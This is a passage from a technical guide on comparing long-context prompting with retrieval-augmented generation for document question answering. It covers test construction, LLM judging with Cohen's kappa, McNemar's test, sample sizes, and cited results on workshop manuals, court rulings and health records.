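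Someone who knows the documents should write each answer and mark every passage it depends on, and a second person should check both. The test should also include questions that the documents can't answer, ideally in about the same proportion as in users' real questions. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 questions about patient histories, of which 286 rested on a false premise. For these, the original dataset listed the hospital stays that had inspired the question as "evidence". The researchers removed these labels because a model would otherwise have earned credit for citing those stays.

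Some questions have several good answers. Cahoon and colleagues checked 100 of their questions and found at least one more valid interpretation for 87 of them. When they scored each response against the reference answer that matched it best, the share of expected facts found rose by 0.12, and one combination of model and method moved from tenth place to fourth. Part of the increase in score is automatic, because the best of several scores can't be lower than the first.

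AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, ran each question with four versions of the input. A developer can use the same versions to check the test itself:

| Input | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|
| No documents | The model knows or guessed the answer |
| Only the marked evidence | The evidence is sufficient and the model can use it |
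| Everything except the marked evidence | The labels missed a passage, or the model knew the answer |
| Everything | The model can find and use the evidence in the full text |

### A fair setup

Both methods should use the same documents. If the collection doesn't fit in the context window, the developer should cut it the way the finished system would, and report results separately for questions whose evidence was cut.

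The search needs tuning before the comparison, on questions that the final test won't use. AlMannaa and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons often relied on a single embedding model, which may have made retrieval look worse than it is. They ran a keyword search and an embedding search side by side and merged the two rankings with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

score = 1 / (c + keyword rank) + 1 / (c + embedding rank)

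The constant c is often 60. With that value, a chunk ranked fifth in both searches scores 2/65, or 0.031. One ranked first in one search and 50th in the other scores 1/61 + 1/110, or 0.025, so the formula favours chunks that both searches rank fairly high. A reranker then chose the final chunks, and the system put them in date order.

Extra components can also make results worse. Izzulhaq found in 2026 that, on Indonesian court rulings, combining keyword and embedding search raised the score by 9.2 points, while a reranker lowered it by 9.0, apparently because it didn't suit the language and the legal text. Developers should therefore test each component separately. They should test the long-context prompt with similar care, including trying the question before and after the documents.

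Both methods also need the same model version, instructions, and limits on reasoning and output. Otherwise the test may measure the benefit of extra reasoning, as probably happened in Belcak and colleagues' comparison.

The developer then runs every question through both methods. Akinrele and colleagues counted failed runs as wrong, because a user who gets no answer hasn't been helped, but for one analysis they also calculated accuracy without the failed runs. A large gap between the two figures points to a technical fault, which may be easy to fix.

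### Scoring answers, citations and refusals

A single score can hide opposite errors, so the developer should record at least four things for each method:

- the share of answerable questions it answers correctly
- the share of answerable questions it refuses
- the share of unanswerable questions it refuses
- how well its citations match the marked evidence.

Citations can be scored for precision and recall. If the analyst's question depends on three passages and the model cites four, including two of those three, precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3. Akinrele and colleagues discarded any citation to text that wasn't in the model's input and gave a score of zero to any question with no valid citations.

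For more than a few dozen questions, most developers will use a language model as the judge. It should see the question, the reference answer and the response, but not which method produced the response. People should grade a sample too, and the usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person each mark 80% of answers correct and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69. The kappa between two people shows how high a kappa is realistic for the judge. When Cahoon and colleagues checked whether responses contained the expected facts, their judge's kappa was 0.51 with one person and 0.60 with another, while the two people's kappa with each other was 0.61. When the task was to choose the more relevant of two responses,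 the judge's kappa was 0.03 with one of two physicians, and the physicians' kappa with each other was 0.29. A developer shouldn't base a decision on a measure that experts can't apply consistently.

A judge that makes mistakes equally often for both methods shrinks the gap between them:

measured gap = true gap × (s + t − 1)

If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, a true gap of 10 percentage points between the two methods will appear as 8. A judge that is harsher on one method, perhaps because that method's answers are longer, can create a gap where none exists.

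### Working through the safety-manual results

The workshop-manual test by Hamilton and colleagues, which covered a manual mill, a computer-controlled lathe and a collaborative robot, shows how to analyse paired results. Both of their models answered all 162 questions with long-context prompting and with a search by meaning, which gives 324 pairs of answers. Long context was right in 237 pairs (73.1%) and retrieval in 212 (65.4%). The published figures imply this breakdown:

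| | Retrieval right | Retrieval wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Long context right | 185 | 52 |
| Long context wrong | 27 | 60 |

McNemar's test, the standard one for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the 79 pairs in which one method was right and the other wrong. If the methods were equally accurate, each of those pairs would be as likely to favour one as the other. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

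(b − c)² / (b + c) = (52 − 27)² / 79 = 7.9

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.5% of the time (p = 0.005). The usual significance threshold is 3.84, which chance alone would exceed 5% of the time. The earlier rule of thumb that b and c should differ by more than 2√(b + c) is the same test, since the square root of 3.84 is about 2. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 2.4 to 13.0 percentage points.

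That calculation treats the 324 pairs as independent, but each question appears twice, once for each model. If the search misses a passage, both models are likely to get the question wrong. At the extreme, if the second model's results exactly repeated the first's, the test would contain only 162 pairs' worth of information. The statistic would halve to 3.96, p would rise to 0.047, and the interval would widen to between 0.2 and 15.2 points. The real uncertainty probably lies between these two cases. A developer can avoid the problem by testing each model separately, or by using a method that groups all the answers to one question, as Akinrele and colleagues did.

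The results are fairly good evidence that long context was more accurate than this particular search method for two small models on these manuals. Hamilton and colleagues chose the method because it had performed strongly in earlier experiments on manufacturing questions, so it wasn't a weak baseline. It is still unclear whether a larger model or more retrieved text would change the gap.

The scores are also somewhat uncertain because GPT-5 Pro was the only judge, and it marked some justified refusals wrong when the reference answer relied on information missing from the text. Hamilton and colleagues argue that this affected all the methods equally, but it may have hurt retrieval more, since models tend to refuse more often when they receive only a few passages.

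Long context used 29.5 times as many input tokens per question (247,754 compared with 8,399) and cost 26 times as much ($0.118 compared with $0.0045). The extra cost works out to about $1.47 for each additional correct answer, which is little to pay for correct advice on an emergency stop but a lot for a routine question. This estimate assumes the full price for every token of the manuals, but the program always sent them in the same order, so caching could reduce the cost. The median response time was 2.8 seconds for long context and 4.0 for the search by meaning, though the difference in average times wasn't statistically significant.

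### How many questions to use

The number of questions needed depends on how small a gap the developer wants to detect and how often only one method is right. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, it is approximately

n ≈ 8 × d / g²

Here g is the gap and d is the share of questions on which only one method is right. In the manuals test, d was 79/324, or 24%. With that value, the developer needs:

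| Gap to detect | Questions |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 770 |
| 10 points | 190 |
| 15 points | 85 |

A test with 162 questions and one model would have only about an even chance of detecting a real gap of 7.7 points. A small test can still rule out a very large gap. If a 5-point gap wouldn't change the decision, the developer doesn't need the 770 questions it would take to detect one.

McNemar's formula becomes unreliable when there are fewer than about 25 questions that only one method gets right. An exact test based on coin-toss probabilities is then safer. In Hamilton and colleagues' comparison of their two models with long context, for example, the larger model gave nine more correct answers, with p = 0.0495 by the formula but 0.078 by the exact test.

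### Court rulings and health records

Retrieval has done better in other tests. Izzulhaq compared the approaches on 50 rulings of Indonesia's Constitutional Court, using 300 questions with human-reviewed answers. With both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini, a simple RAG system did better than a more elaborate one, and both did better than long context. On long rulings, simple RAG scored 0.803 and long context scored 0.205.

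These scores measure faithfulness, usually defined as how much of an answer the supplied text supports. An answer can be faithful to a retrieved passage and still be wrong, for example if it reports one party's argument as the court's decision. The scoring may also have favoured RAG, because it is easier to check a claim against a few passages than against a whole ruling. Even so, 0.205 is so low that something probably went wrong when these models processed long rulings. Both models are inexpensive and old for late 2026, so a developer with a stronger model should repeat the test before ruling out long context.

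Cahoon and colleagues' health-record benchmark has 508 questions, and the patients in the underlying sample had a median of 400 notes each. Many records were too long for any context window, so their "long context" method filled the window with the most recent notes. Their embedding search gave the model 50 chunks, about 50,000 tokens. Across the nine models, the search method found at least as many of the expected facts as the recent-notes method and used 69% fewer tokens on average. The largest gain was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheap model.

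The next table shows how much the share of expected facts found fell for two kinds of harder question.

| Method | Evidence from several visits | Evidence over 180,000 tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent notes, full window | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Most recent notes, 180,000 tokens | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| Embedding search | −0.13 | No significant fall |
| Keyword search | −0.14 | No significant fall |
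| Agentic search (two Claude models) | −0.20 | No significant fall |

The second column mostly reflects truncation. In the first column, retrieval had no advantage, and agentic search did worst. The agent could search only by keyword and averaged just four to six steps, so a better agent might do well.

Truncation doesn't fully explain retrieval's advantage. Akinrele and colleagues' patient histories averaged about 35,000 tokens, which most current models can accept whole, but retrieving chunks of the original conversations still generally gave better results than supplying the full history. AlMannaa and colleagues' tuned search also beat the full notes overall, though it did worse on questions that required following a patient over time. Both groups used models with downloadable weights, and AlMannaa and colleagues' models had only 7 billion or 32 billion parameters.

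The documents probably matter too. Clinicians often copy text from one note into the next, so a record can contain the same finding many times under different dates. Cahoon and colleagues describe cases in which the right note was in the input but the model confused it with others. When given the recent notes, one model mixed up separate hospital stays and missed the result that identified the bacteria behind a urinary infection. The same model found that result with embedding search. Manuals for three machines should contain fewer near-copies. No study has tested the same models and scoring on all three kinds of document, so it isn't possible to separate the effect of the documents from that of the models.

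### Signs of a flawed test

Several faults can decide the result before the methods are really compared:

- The overall score counts refusals as correct and has no separate figure for answerable questions. On Akinrele and colleagues' questions, a system that refused everything would score 28.6%.
- One model does all the judging, and nobody has checked it. AlMannaa and colleagues' judge was Qwen2.5-32B, a version of which was also one of the models it graded. Any preference for its own style would distort a ranking of models more than a comparison of two methods that use the same model.
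- There are too few questions. With the 38 answerable questions in Banerjee and colleagues' smaller test on scientific papers, a single question is worth 2.6 points.
- One method is guaranteed the evidence and the other has to search for it.
- The developer tried many search settings on the test questions and reported the best one.
- The program cut the "full text" to fit without recording it.

### From errors to repairs

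After scoring, the developer should read the questions that at least one method got wrong. Comparing the search results with the marked evidence shows whether the search found the right passages, and the run with only that evidence shows whether the model could answer correctly from them.

| Error pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Only long context is right, and the search missed a passage | The passage ranked too low | A larger k or a reranker if it ranked just below the cutoff; titles in chunks or keyword search if it ranked far below |
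| Only long context is right, but the search found every passage | The chunk lost a heading, date or unit | Pass on the surrounding section |
| The search finds the first fact but not the one that depends on it | The original question doesn't name what to look for | Let the model search again |
| Only retrieval is right | The model overlooked the evidence or used a distractor | Use retrieval, a stronger model, or have the model quote the evidence before answering |
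| Long context fails only on the largest collections | The text was cut, or it exceeds the effective context length | Use retrieval for those collections |
| Both are wrong, but the evidence alone is enough | The search missed the passages, and the model overlooked them in the full text | Agentic search, or process each document separately |
| Both are wrong even with the evidence alone | Faulty reasoning or a wrong reference answer | Check the reference, then try a stronger model or do the calculation in code |
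| RAG refuses answerable questions | The search missed the evidence | Send refused questions to the full text |
| The model answers unanswerable questions | It uses a similar fact or its own memory | Tell it to refuse, and check separately that the evidence is sufficient |
| Answers are right but citations are incomplete | The model cites only part of the evidence | Require a citation for each fact |
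| Counts and lists are too short | Evidence is spread across the whole collection | Extract items from each document and add them up in code |
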